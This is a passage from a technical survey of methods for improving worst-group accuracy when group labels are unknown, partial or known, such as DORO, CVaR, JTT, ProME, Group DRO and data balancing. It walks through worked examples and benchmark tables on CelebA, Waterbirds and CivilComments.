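Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), adds one operation to the training step, dropping the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses before finding the threshold. With ε = 0.1, this removes the case with a loss of 2.4 from the example batch. CVaR at α = 0.2 then covers 1.8 of the nine remaining cases, so the case with a loss of 1.4 gets 56% of the gradient and the one with 0.8 gets 44%. The worst weighted loss falls from 1.9 to 1.13. Dropped cases stay in the training set and count again as soon as their losses are no longer among the highest.

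The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised mean worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them. On COMPAS, the best method beats ERM by only 0.4 points. CelebA shows the largest gain but also the largest loss of average accuracy, which fell from 95.0% with ERM to 82.8% with CVaR and 83.9% with χ²-DRO. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy, but on CelebA trimming lowered the average for χ²-DRO to 82.2%. On CivilComments, average accuracy was 92.0%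 with ERM and between 89.1% and 90.5% with the other four methods.

All these results depend on group labels in the validation set, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose α, ε and the stopping epoch. The choice of epoch matters because worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation during training of 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR with DORO.

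Trimming can remove much of the neglected group when that group is tiny. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 when α was 0.2, and Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. If they had the highest losses, DORO would drop more than half of them at ε = 0.005 and all of them at ε = 0.01, which the paper also uses. The results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, but nothing in the method prevents it.

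The theory doesn't help here either. Suppose that the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ² for every model. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group risk is then at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

With α = 0.0085 and ε = 0.005, this expression is about 25σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, however, the average loss of a group with share α is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 11σ. For groups and noise levels like those in CelebA, the theorem's bound is therefore weaker than one that holds for any model.

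### The best α is not the size of the smallest group

The developer is supposed to know only the minimal share α. On CelebA, its true value is about 0.008. When Zhai and colleagues tried different values of α with ε = 0.01, both DORO methods reached their best worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, about thirty times the true share. Without trimming, the best values were 0.1 for CVaR and 0.3 for χ²-DRO.

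Label noise is a plausible explanation. If 0.5% of the training images (about 810) have wrong labels, they could make up more than 60% of the worst 0.8% of the data (about 1,300 images), but at most 2% of the worst quarter. Small values of α also leave little to learn from in each step, since the worst 0.8% of a batch of 128 is a single image.

A larger α gives up most of the guarantee. Losses are nonnegative, so a group with a share $\alpha_k$ below α can't contribute more total loss than the worst fraction α does:

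$$\alpha_k R_k\le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_k\le\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_k}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

With α = 0.25, the upper bound on the loss for blond men is 29 times the CVaR loss. A developer who trains this way relies on blond men's losses being typical of the hardest quarter of the data.

It also means that α can't come from a census or any other source that gives the size of the smallest group. The developer has to tune α instead, and tuning it for the worst group requires group labels that the developer doesn't have.

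### When only mistakes count

People usually judge a classifier by its 0/1 loss, which measures how often it is wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, under this loss, DRO over unknown groups ranks models the same way as ordinary training.

Their result covers every ball based on an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes χ² and Kullback–Leibler. For each ball, as in the χ² formula for error rates, the worst weighted error depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it until it reaches 100%. The classifier with the fewest mistakes therefore also has the lowest worst weighted error. The result holds for any model and any amount of data, provided the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) extends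 the pessimistic conclusion to CVaR.

Developers train with graded losses, however, and Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for that case. One assumes that the model can represent any function, that the developer has the true data distribution instead of a sample, and that the loss belongs to a broad class that includes the logistic loss and cross-entropy. DRO then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most likely label for every input. ERM would also find this classifier. Such a flexible model can treat each input separately, so changing the inputs' weights doesn't force a compromise between them.

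Gupta and colleagues report a similar result for a large class of constraint sets, in binary classification with the 0/1 loss. They argue that the game can still be useful because, with a finite sample, ERM may not find the Bayes optimal classifier, and the constraint set gives the learner information about a property of that classifier.

The other theorem is closer to practice because it allows limited data and any model trained with gradients, including neural networks. It assumes a differentiable loss and a model with a single real-valued output, as in binary classification. Under these assumptions, every stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss function, which gives large losses more weight. For χ²-DRO, this follows from the training step. Once η has settled, the weights are proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$, as they are when minimizing the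 average of $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2$. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO targets the same classifier as ERM but is more sensitive to outliers.

That conclusion requires the steeper loss to be sensible for classification. It is enough that an example on the decision boundary still gets some weight, which always happens with the Kullback–Leibler ball but not always with χ²-DRO. Under the logistic loss, an example on the boundary has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The simulation in *Fairness Without Demographics* used a threshold of 0.95, so neither boundary examples nor correctly classified ones had any influence on training. The condition failed, so the success of χ²-DRO there doesn't contradict the theorem.

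Hu and colleagues trained linear models on eight datasets, using a Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius of 0.5. They compared ERM and DRO in twelve settings. The shares of the classes could change in eight of them, and the shares of subcategories could change in the other four. DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve. They also measured the worst error under changes in the groups' shares, which DRO is meant to reduce. On this measure, DRO did worse than ERM in nine settings, equally well in one and better in two. On a satellite-image dataset, for instance, the worst error was 39.5% with ERM and 47.9% with DRO.

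In the CelebA results of Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. Both findings can be true. The CVaR model had an average error of 17.2%, against 5.0% for ERM, so by the 0/1 theorem its worst error over all subsets of a given size was at least as high as that of the ERM model. But blond men are only one such subset, and the CVaR model did better on the worst of the groups that the evaluators had picked. The theorem rules out a better guarantee for every possible group, but training with a graded loss may still help the groups that matter, depending on whether they have higher losses than other hard examples.

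### Choosing a model at random

The 0/1 theorem applies only to deterministic classifiers, so *Boosted CVaR Classification* picks a model at random for each prediction, as Gupta and colleagues do in their game.

Suppose three models are each wrong on a different 10% of the data. Each has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of the data can consist entirely of its mistakes. If one of the three is chosen uniformly at random to answer each example, the average error is still 10%, but the mistakes are spread over 30% of the data, and each example there has an error probability of one third. The CVaR error therefore falls to 33%.

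*Boosted CVaR Classification* finds the models with boosting. In each round, it solves a linear program to find the weights, within the CVaR cap, that are worst for the models trained so far, then trains another model on the weighted data. After the last round, a second linear program on the validation set determines how often to use each model. The method assumes that for any permitted weights, the learner can find a model with a weighted error of at most $g$. The ensemble's CVaR error then comes as close to $g$ as desired after enough rounds. The plain version may need a number of models proportional to $1/\alpha$, while the number needed by a regularized version grows only with $\log(1/\alpha)$.

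The result depends mostly on the assumption about $g$. If all three models in the example were wrong on the same 10%, choosing among them at random would leave the CVaR error at 100%. Boosting helps only if the learner can produce a model that does well on the neglected group when the weights emphasize that group.

Random predictions are also awkward to use, since two people with identical records may get different answers. Gupta and colleagues say they would prefer a deterministic ensemble, in which the models vote. For binary classification, they show that the worst weighted error of the vote is at most twice that of the random ensemble. In the example with three models, the vote makes no mistakes, because two of the three models are right on each case. But the vote is deterministic, so its CVaR error depends only on its average error, and it beats ERM by this measure only if it makes fewer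 mistakes overall.

### Guessing the groups from the data

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to an adversary that can weight each example independently. They recommend tying the weights of related examples, which requires someone to specify which examples are related. Several methods try to infer these relationships from the inputs and labels alone.

Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across parts of the data called environments. *ZIN* (2022) shows that this is impossible in general without a record of the environments, unless the developer adds information or makes further assumptions. Suppose that features A and B each match the label on 80% of the examples, independently of each other. The data could come from two equally large environments in which A matches 80% of the time in both, while B matches 90% of the time in one and 70% in the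 other. The same pooled data could also come from environments in which B is constant and A varies. A developer should rely on A in the first case and on B in the second, but no algorithm given only the pooled data can tell which case holds.

CVaR avoids this difficulty by protecting every sufficiently large subset, but this makes it pessimistic. A method that targets particular groups has to compensate for the missing information.

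*ZIN* requires auxiliary information $Z$ about each example, such as the date or place of a record. It learns a function that uses $Z$ to divide the examples softly among $K$ environments. It also trains a separate classifier for each environment and measures how much better these do than a single shared classifier. Training adjusts the function to widen this gap and the shared classifier to narrow it. The method works only if $Z$ is related to how the environments differ, so the developer needs no group labels but does need a good guess about which recorded information matters.

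Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, make the adversary a model too. It computes an example's weight from its features and label, and learns to raise the weights where the classifier does badly. Similar examples get similar weights, so a simple adversary can't easily single out one mislabelled record among many ordinary ones. The method assumes that a model as simple as the adversary can identify the neglected group from the features and labels. A more flexible adversary could find more complicated groups, but it could also go back to giving high weights to individual outliers.

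Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, uses the mistakes of an ordinary model to guess which examples belong to neglected groups. It trains a first model with ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. The assumption is that the first model picks up a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, and therefore fails mainly on the neglected groups.

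Giving the collected examples extra weight can help even if most of them are not from the neglected group. Suppose the first model misclassified 8,100 examples in CelebA, or 5%, including every blond man. Blond men would then make up 17% of the examples with extra weight, compared with 0.85% of the dataset. Mislabelled examples would also get extra weight, so JTT still has the problem that DORO addresses.

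*ProME* collects published worst-group accuracies for JTT and other methods and adds its own. EIIL takes a trained reference model and searches for the division of the data on which that model looks least invariant. XRM infers groups from the mistakes that two classifiers make on held-out data, and passes these groups to Group DRO. DFR refits only the last layer of an ERM model, using data in which every group has equal weight, and does not guess groups.

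| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| EIIL | Validation, for selection | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| JTT | Validation, for selection | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| DFR | Validation, for fitting and selection | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | Validation, for fitting and selection | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
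| Group DRO | Training, and validation for selection | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

The numbers other than ProME's come from different papers with different training procedures, so small differences mean little. The gap between ERM and JTT also overstates what the guessed groups contribute, because JTT had labelled validation data for selection and ERM didn't. XRM is the most interesting entry for a developer with no group labels. It averages 83.1% over the three datasets, almost the same as the 83.4% for Group DRO with every training label.

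ProME estimates the groups from the model's internal representation. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the representations of the examples in each class to get a prototype for that class. An example's margin is how much closer it lies to the prototype of its own class than to that of the other class. Examples below the median margin form one environment and the rest form the other. Training continues with penalties for differences in risk between the two environments, and for a classifier that would fit either environment better if rescaled. In a second stage, ProME freezes several saved versions of the model, refits the last layer of each on validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

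As with JTT, the idea is that a shortcut makes the neglected examples look like the wrong class. *ProME* proves that the neglected examples all have lower margins than the rest if the shortcut and the true signal form separate directions in the representation and the noise is small. On the Waterbirds training data, its split into halves identified birds on the wrong background with a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a split can't do much better than 75% when the neglected examples are rare.

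The same arithmetic limits what the split can achieve, because a group's share of half the data can be at most twice its share of the whole. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and can make up at most 2.3% of the low-margin half.

*ProME* also has a theorem that bounds the worst risk over the true groups by the worst risk over the guessed environments, plus a penalty for the distance between each true group and the nearest environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group that makes up 2.3% of an environment is at a distance of at least 0.977 from it, so the theorem can't guarantee an accuracy above 2.3% for waterbirds on land and doesn't explain the 93.1% in the table.

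Comparisons within the paper suggest that ProME's gains come from refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting. One had no invariance penalty, one took its environments from a separate frozen model, and one split the data by loss instead of margin. After refitting with group labels, all four were between 90.3% and 91.6%, and the version that split by loss had the highest accuracy. On CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread between versions from 10.0 points to 0.3. ProME's 8.6-point lead over DFR on that dataset is therefore unlikely to come from the way it guesses the groups.

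## Training when all the groups are known

If every training example has a group label, a developer can measure each group's loss and doesn't have to guess which hard examples matter. Group DRO uses the labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm for it that works with large neural networks and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### One round of Group DRO

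The algorithm keeps a weight $q_k$ for each group, and all the weights start out equal. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one of its training examples, $z$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell(\theta;z)$ of the current model on that example.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;z))$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
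4. Update the model with a gradient step whose size depends on the new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$.

The step sizes are $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. Drawing the groups at equal rates offsets differences in group size, while the weights respond to differences in loss. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss in each round, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

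In a made-up problem, the model is a single number θ, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and a person's value. Everyone in group A has the value 0, everyone in group B has 0.5, and everyone in group C has 2. The groups make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the data, so ERM gives θ = 0.4 and leaves group C with a loss of 2.56. Group DRO starts from this model with $\eta_q=0.4$ and $\eta_\theta=0.2$, and draws C first and then A.

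| Round | Group drawn | Its loss | Weights of A, B and C afterwards | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.400 |
| 1 | C | 2.56 | 20.9%, 20.9%, 58.2% | 0.772 |
| 2 | A | 0.60 | 25.1%, 19.8%, 55.1% | 0.695 |

In the first round, C's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.4\times2.56}=2.78$ before rescaling, and the model moves 0.372 towards C. By the second round, A's loss has risen, so A regains some weight and the model moves back by 0.078. After two rounds, the worst loss has fallen from 2.56 to 1.70. Over many rounds with small enough steps, the average of θ approaches 1, where A and C both have a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0.25.

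Equal weights for the three groups would give θ = 0.83 and leave C with a loss of 1.36. Other fixed weights give θ = 1, for example one half each for A and C and zero for B. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist if the loss is convex, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first. For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, such weights may not exist.

### Why large networks need regularization

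Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that the algorithm did much less than expected for networks trained in the usual way. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, this time with only four groups, defined by hair colour and sex. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
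|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so there was little left for Group DRO to improve. The networks had memorized the small groups' training images without learning to recognize new ones. The paper concludes that Group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, which is true for CelebA but seems inconsistent with Group DRO's 16.9-point lead on Waterbirds.

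The penalty in the second row adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised the multiplier from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, which prevented the network from fitting every training image. ERM then fit the smallest groups poorly, and its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds training group fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO kept that figure at 97.5%. The stronger penalty therefore made ERM worse on the worst group and helped only when combined with Group DRO.

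These results are now mainly of historical interest because later ERM baselines are much stronger. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 hyperparameter combinations for each method and used group labels in the validation set to choose among them. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for Group DRO.

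A theoretical explanation for the failure in the first row comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider every method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This covers ERM, fixed reweighting and Group DRO, as well as the methods for unknown groups based on CVaR and χ² balls. For a linear model with squared loss, the step is

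$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Each step adds multiples of the inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, so training can reach only the points that such sums produce. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of these points fits all the labels, so training ends at that point under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero.

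Suppose a linear model is trained from zero on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and −1. The only parameters that training can reach and that fit both examples are (1, −1, 0), the first input minus the second. Giving the second example a hundred times the weight of the first makes the model fit that example sooner but doesn't change the final parameters. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

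They prove related results for other models:

- For linear classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. The weights have no influence on this direction as long as none of them shrinks to zero.
- For fully connected networks with squared loss, the predictions approach those of ERM as the network gets wider.
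- A weak penalty on the parameters changes little. If the training loss of such a wide network ends up below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by an amount of order √ε. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the network fit the training data noticeably worse, as it was in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The theorems assume a small learning rate and, in most cases, example weights that settle at positive values. They also assume that training continues indefinitely, so they don't apply to the early-stopped networks in the last row of the table. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that extremely wide networks may learn differently from ordinary ones. The paper's title is therefore broader than its theorems justify. Reweighting makes no difference once a model of this kind fits every training example, but it can still help a model that doesn't.

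### Making the groups equally large

A developer with group labels can also simply balance the data before training. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often. Idrissi and colleagues compared both with Group DRO on four datasets. One of them, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its groups combine this label with whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", because negation is a shortcut for contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

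| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Subsampling does well even though it discards most of the training data, keeping only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first, partly because it is fast. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for Group DRO.

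Subsampling also depends much less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12.0 for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, averaged over the datasets. This fits the theory. A discarded example has a weight of exactly zero, so the network doesn't have to fit it, and removing examples can move the final decision boundary even when reweighting them can't.

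*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups by discarding data lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin linear classifier in a setting with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common. Intuitively, this may be because a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and so has more influence on the boundary, which depends on the points nearest to it.

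Reweighting keeps the variety of the large groups, but it repeats the small groups many times. If CelebA's four groups are drawn equally often, a single pass shows the network each blond man about 29 times and leaves out more than half of the dark-haired women. Early stopping matters more for reweighting than for subsampling, partly because these repetitions make the small groups easy to memorize.

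Group DRO has the advantage of adjusting the weights during training, which can matter when groups of equal size differ in difficulty. On MultiNLI it beat both balancing methods by more than 8 points. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that reweighting did worse than ERM on this dataset (64.8% against 66.4%). Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic here. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps with few examples and the network must learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the shortcut but discards most of the data or, with early stopping, barely uses it.

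### Collecting data for chosen groups

Neither balancing nor Group DRO gives the model new examples of a rare group. A developer who can still collect data can add some, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often unnecessary to add enough to make all groups equally large.

They use a simplified model with two normally distributed features. One reflects the label, like the appearance of a bird, and the other reflects a second attribute, like the background. For any mixture of the four groups in training, they calculate the most accurate linear classifier on that mixture and its accuracy on test data with equally large groups. When the two features are equally informative, balanced training data give 92.1% accuracy. Among 117,649 evenly spaced mixtures, the best tenth all reach at least 91.8%.

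An unbalanced mixture can do just as well as a balanced one. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and half are landbirds, and 90% of each kind are on land. The two groups on water then each make up only 5% of the data. But the background gives no information about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it, as it would with balanced data.

Pan and colleagues decide what to collect by calculating which small change in the mixture would raise the average accuracy over the groups fastest, then moving the mixture in that direction. To do this, they must estimate how easily the network can separate each attribute. They tested the method on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars on different backgrounds. From three starting mixtures, moving in the calculated direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance.

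They chose these starting points because the two directions disagreed there and the theory predicted a large difference, so the gain in a typical project is probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that the training mixture is known without sampling error, and it leaves out memorization, which is often the main problem with a very small group. It maximizes the average over groups, but worst-group accuracy also improved in the cases they studied. On a variant of Waterbirds, for example, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with oversampling to a balanced mixture and 54.1% with oversampling to the calculated mixture.

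### Problems that group labels don't solve

Even with a strong penalty, Group DRO can fit a tiny group much better in training than in testing. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the 56 waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term that depends on the group's size $n_k$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\left\{\hat R_k(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right\}.$$

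The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter, and $C=2$ did best on the validation data. At that value, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore remains the worst group for longer, and training keeps lowering its loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At $C=4$, the correction was too large, and the larger groups did worse. The term also adds no data, so the network still has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn from.

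Another problem arises when one group is harder to predict than the others. Suppose that group A has a loss of 0.62 and that no model could get it below 0.60, perhaps because its labels are noisy. Group B has a loss of 0.40 but could reach 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on A, whose loss can fall by at most 0.02. If each update uses each group's average loss and $\eta_q=0.1$, A has nine times B's weight after 100 updates and 81 times after 200, as long as the losses stay the same. B's loss can even rise during training, because it doesn't affect the worst-group loss until it reaches A's.

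*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in medical data, where each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. Some combinations reveal less about the outcome than others, so some groups have a higher loss under any model. The method replaces each group's loss with its excess loss, which is the loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. In the example, the excess losses are 0.02 for A and 0.30 for B, so training focuses on B.

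Konti and colleagues estimate each group's lowest achievable loss by training models on that group alone. They hold out part of the group's data, choose and train a model on the rest, measure its loss on the held-out part, and repeat this until every patient has been held out once. They then average the results and subtract an uncertainty margin that is larger for small groups, because an estimate that is too high makes it look as if the group's loss can't be reduced much further.

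The paper reports reductions of up to 79% in worst-group loss, but these come from the full method, which also shares information between groups in a new way. A drawback of excess loss itself is that if a hospital has recorded poor data for some patients, the method will accept a high loss for them because their lowest achievable loss will be high.

With several attributes, the developer must also choose which combinations to treat as groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on CelebA by replacing sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and adding four attributes that weren't associated with the suspected shortcut, such as eyeglasses. Combined with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right attributes and 37.8% for ERM, so it kept most of its advantage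 over ERM.

CelebA is large enough for such a test, with an average of about 2,500 images per combination, but a rare combination can still be a problem. The algorithm draws all groups equally often, so in one pass of 162,770 draws across 64 groups, it would draw each image in a group of ten about 250 times.

### How many examples are needed

Knowing the groups saves little data if the developer has to work with a random sample. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and a group makes up a share α of the population. A random sample of $n$ examples contains about $\alpha n$ members of the group, so the standard error of the group's average loss is at most about $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha n})$.

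Without group labels, the developer can estimate the CVaR loss instead. At the best threshold η, the CVaR formula averages $(\ell_i-\eta)_+/\alpha$ over the sample. This term is nonzero for at most a fraction α of the examples and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so its average has a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. The precision is similar to that with labels, but the developer loses the tighter upper bound that Group DRO gives.

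The saving is much larger if the developer can choose which groups to sample from. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expectation, 1,015 examples per group are enough to measure all four CelebA group losses to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Sampling each group separately therefore takes 4,060 examples, while a random sample would need about 119,000 to include 1,015 blond men, the smallest group.

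These numbers are for a single model chosen in advance. Training compares many models, and the more it compares, the greater the risk that one looks good by chance. Comparing a million models with the same precision takes about 3,800 examples per group, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. For a network that can memorize its training set, however, counting models in this way gives almost no information about how many examples are needed.

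Sagawa and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the algorithm itself when the loss is convex. After $T$ rounds with $K$ groups, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged model exceeds the best possible value by at most

$$2K\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log K)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. If each round uses a new example, $T$ is also the number of examples. With all three limits equal to 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 takes about 611,000 rounds for 4 groups and 338 million for 64. Nobody should plan a dataset with such a cautious bound, but it does show how quickly the guarantee weakens when the developer crosses more attributes. For unknown groups, Duchi and Namkoong have proved bounds for particular constraint sets, but Sagawa and colleagues point out that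 this work, too, leaves out networks large enough to memorize the training data.

### Group DRO in 2026

Kim and colleagues use Group DRO to adapt TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables that did badly on minority groups in their simulation. They keep almost all of the model fixed and train only a small network that controls how much weight TabPFN gives to each labelled row when it predicts a new one. This network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total. They use the 2019 update rule, with the correction for group size and $C=5$.

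However, they estimate the groups by clustering the rows within each class by TabPFN's internal representation. The results therefore show what the algorithm can do with a good guess at the groups, but they don't measure the value of true group labels.

On five tabular datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training objective, Group DRO. When Kim and colleagues trained the same small network with ERM, worst-group accuracy was 47.3%. Group DRO also led ERM by at least 20 points whenever they trained other parts of TabPFN or the whole model.

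TabPFN didn't show the problems reported in 2019, although it has enough capacity to memorize its training data. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues compute the group losses on 30% of the training rows and let TabPFN use only the labels of the other 70%, so it can't lower its loss on a row by looking up that row's label. They also choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, again using estimated groups.

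The method changed the predictions as intended. In the simulation, the median weight that TabPFN gave to rows from the test row's own group rose from 23% to 56% for minority test rows and fell from 97% to 64% for majority test rows.

The gains were smaller on ACS Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person's income is high. When the training and test data came from the same state, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% on average over three states. In one of them, Massachusetts, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, and adapting the model with Group DRO lowered it to 70.9%.

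## Training when only some attributes are known

A dataset may record everyone's race but not their sex. The developer can apply Group DRO or balancing to race and hope that the model also improves on groups that depend on sex. But correcting for a known attribute can lower accuracy on groups whose attribute wasn't recorded, because a model that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

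### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Models trained on their UrbanCars dataset learn to recognise a car's body type. In the training images, both the background and a second object correlate with the body type, so the model can use either as a shortcut. The training set has 4,000 images of each body type, and the validation and test sets have 500 images each, according to the paper's supplement. Because the classes are the same size in training, class imbalance can't explain the model's failures.

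Li and colleagues measure accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training data, then measure how far it drops on images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. These three gaps reveal changes that worst-group accuracy can hide, since the worst group will usually be one in which both shortcuts mislead.

Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

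*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a newer example on UrbanCars. JTT, which guesses the neglected groups from an ordinary model's mistakes, closed the background gap but widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% with ERM to 71.2% with JTT. This is indirect evidence about known attributes, because JTT trains on guessed groups.

Alavi also explains the effect with a simple model. Suppose each feature agrees with the label on some fraction $p$ of the training examples, and the features are independent once the label is fixed. The best linear classifier gives each feature the strength $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is right when the total strength of the features that point to the correct label exceeds the total strength of those that point to the wrong one. Correcting for a shortcut sets its strength to zero.

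In the following made-up case, the bird's appearance agrees with the label 92% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2. The table gives the total for images in which the bird's appearance points to the correct label:

| Misleading shortcuts | No correction | Watermark corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
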